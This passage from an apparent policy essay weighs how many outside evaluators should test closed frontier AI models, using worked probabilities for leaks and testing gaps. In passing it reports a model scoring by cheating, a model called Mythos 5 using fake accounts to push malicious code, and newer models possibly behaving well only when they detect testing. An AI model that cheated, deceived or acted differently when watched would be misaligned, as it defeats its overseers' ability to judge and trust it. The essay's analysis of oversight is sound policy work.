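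Sharing tools eases this shortage. The UK institute gives away software that helps evaluators follow an agent's work through long transcripts, and a program, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. Evaluators can also specialise, so that a second group testing biology risks does not need to employ hackers. But people who can judge whether a model would help build a weapon will stay scarce for years, and a country with only two of them should probably put them on the same team.

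Developers complain, with some reason, about repeated requests from evaluators. Charnock and colleagues accept that each outside test requires company staff to set up and secure access, and that some companies lack people with experience of this work. They suggest standard terms and a single liaison at the company. Evaluators could also make one joint request, as the UK institute and the US centre did in 2024. A joint test saves the developer time, but if both teams share one connection, a single fault can stop both.

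### Contradictory results and lenient testers

Many seemingly contradictory results from different evaluators are compatible. If one evaluator gets a model to break into a network and another fails, the model can still do it. A success sets a lower limit on a model's abilities, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). Readers judging ability should therefore normally use the highest credible score, but they should first check how it was obtained, since METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol counted cheating as success.

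Disagreements about a model's motives are harder to settle. Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they examined after the July incident, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they could tell they were being tested. If they could tell, the improvement might disappear in real use. A hospital deciding whether to trust a newer model would rather know about this dispute than read one confident report, even if it can't tell who is right.

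The risk from lenient evaluators depends on who sees their results. Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of missing a serious danger, independently of the others. If a developer can collect reports in private and publish only the best one, it gets a clean report 27% of the time from three evaluators and 47% of the time from six. If every evaluator publishes and readers act on any credible warning, the danger goes unnoticed only when all of them miss it, which happens 0.1% of the time with three evaluators. So adding evaluators makes things worse when the developer chooses which report to publish, but much better when every evaluator publishes. Developers should have to name everyone who tested a model, and evaluators should refuse contracts that let the developer withhold a result.

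Having only one evaluator doesn't prevent leniency either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the UK institute relies on companies' goodwill, and a sole evaluator in that position has good reason to be lenient. It may have slightly more bargaining power if the developer badly wants an outside report and has no other evaluator to ask.

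### Weighing leaks against gaps

If each site independently has a 2% chance per year of a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year among n sites is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 5.9% for three sites and 11.4% for six. For gaps, we can use the earlier invented figures, in which half of each evaluator's 20% yearly risk of losing access comes from one shared event.

| Evaluators | Chance of a gap | Chance of a serious leak |
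|---|---|---|
| Three exposed to the shared event | 10.1% | 5.9% |
| Six exposed | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| Three exposed and one outside it | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| Two exposed and one outside | 2.2% | 5.9% |
| One exposed and one outside | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Three more evaluators of the same kind nearly double the chance of a leak and barely change the chance of a gap. Even if they cost nothing, they would be worthwhile only if a gap did about 45 times as much harm as a leak. A single evaluator outside the shared event cuts the chance of a gap to a fifth of what it was, because a gap would then require that evaluator to fail in the same year as all the others. It is worth adding if a gap does at least a quarter as much harm as a leak. In the last row, the chances of a leak and of a gap are both lower with two evaluators that have nothing in common than with six that share a weakness.

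Differences between evaluators therefore matter more than their number, but this depends on the assumptions.

| Changed assumption | Gap with three exposed | After adding three more exposed | After adding one outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| The shared event has a 1% chance instead of 10% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| There is no shared event | 0.8% | 0.006% | 0.16% |
| The outside evaluator fails half the time | 10.1% | 10.0% | 5.1% |

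Adding more evaluators of the same kind is better than adding an outside evaluator only if events that affect them all at once are extremely rare. The two options break even when the chance of such an event is about 0.2% a year, or one in 500 years. The export order of June 2026 was such an event. The conclusion holds even if the outside evaluator is fairly unreliable.

The result is more sensitive to the leak figures. If the newcomer had a 10% chance of a leak instead of 2%, the total chance of a leak would rise from 5.9% to 15.3%, and adding the newcomer would be a mistake unless a gap did more harm than a leak. The calculation also treats all leaks as equally bad, although an evaluator that can only ask questions could leak much less than one that holds a copy of the model. Leaks may also share causes, as the faulty tests from Anthropic's partner did. If so, the chance that any site leaks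 is lower than the table suggests, but several sites may leak together.

A leak could also cause a gap if the developer responds by shutting out every evaluator. Suppose this happens in one-fifth of the years that have a leak. The chance of a gap is then 11.2% with three exposed evaluators and 12.1% with six, so adding more of them leaves the public worse off.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that an outside evaluator exists, because no evaluator of a closed model is independent of every event that could stop its work. An American non-profit might have kept working through the June export order, but not if the developer had decided to end all testing. Whoever chooses a new evaluator should specify which event it is meant to withstand.

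### Which questions deserve a second or third evaluator

It is worth having a second evaluator answer a question if people must act on the answer before they could get it by testing the public model, and if a missing or wrong answer could lead to irreversible harm. The second evaluator should be able to keep working through the event most likely to stop the first. If no such evaluator is available, the money is better spent on the first one's security and staff.

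A third evaluator is worthwhile if one avoidable event could still stop the other two, or if the answer depends so much on interpretation that two evaluators could deadlock. In either case, adding the third should reduce the expected harm from gaps more than it increases the expected harm from leaks.

| Question about a closed model | Outside evaluators | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can it break into defended networks? | Two, under different governments | Defenders need a warning by release day |
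| Can it help make a biological or chemical weapon? | Two, with very few staff | A gap and a leaked finding could both be disastrous |
| Does it deceive people or exceed its instructions? | Three, using different methods | Experts disagree about what the behaviour means |
| What do its internals reveal after retraining? | One, on the developer's premises | This access carries the greatest risk of tampering |
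| How good is it at mathematics or office work? | One | Anyone can repeat the test after release |

The numbers are judgements, and a government that trusted its evaluators' security more would reasonably choose higher ones. Each number covers one whole question, so a small non-profit could be the second evaluator for deception and do nothing on weapons. The UK institute and METR could be the pair in the first row if METR had the hacking tests.

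Before running a model with its safeguards off, any site should show that it can watch the test live, cut the connection at once and search its records afterwards. Some promising evaluators would fail that check today, but they could still test public versions and open-weight models while they work to meet those requirements.
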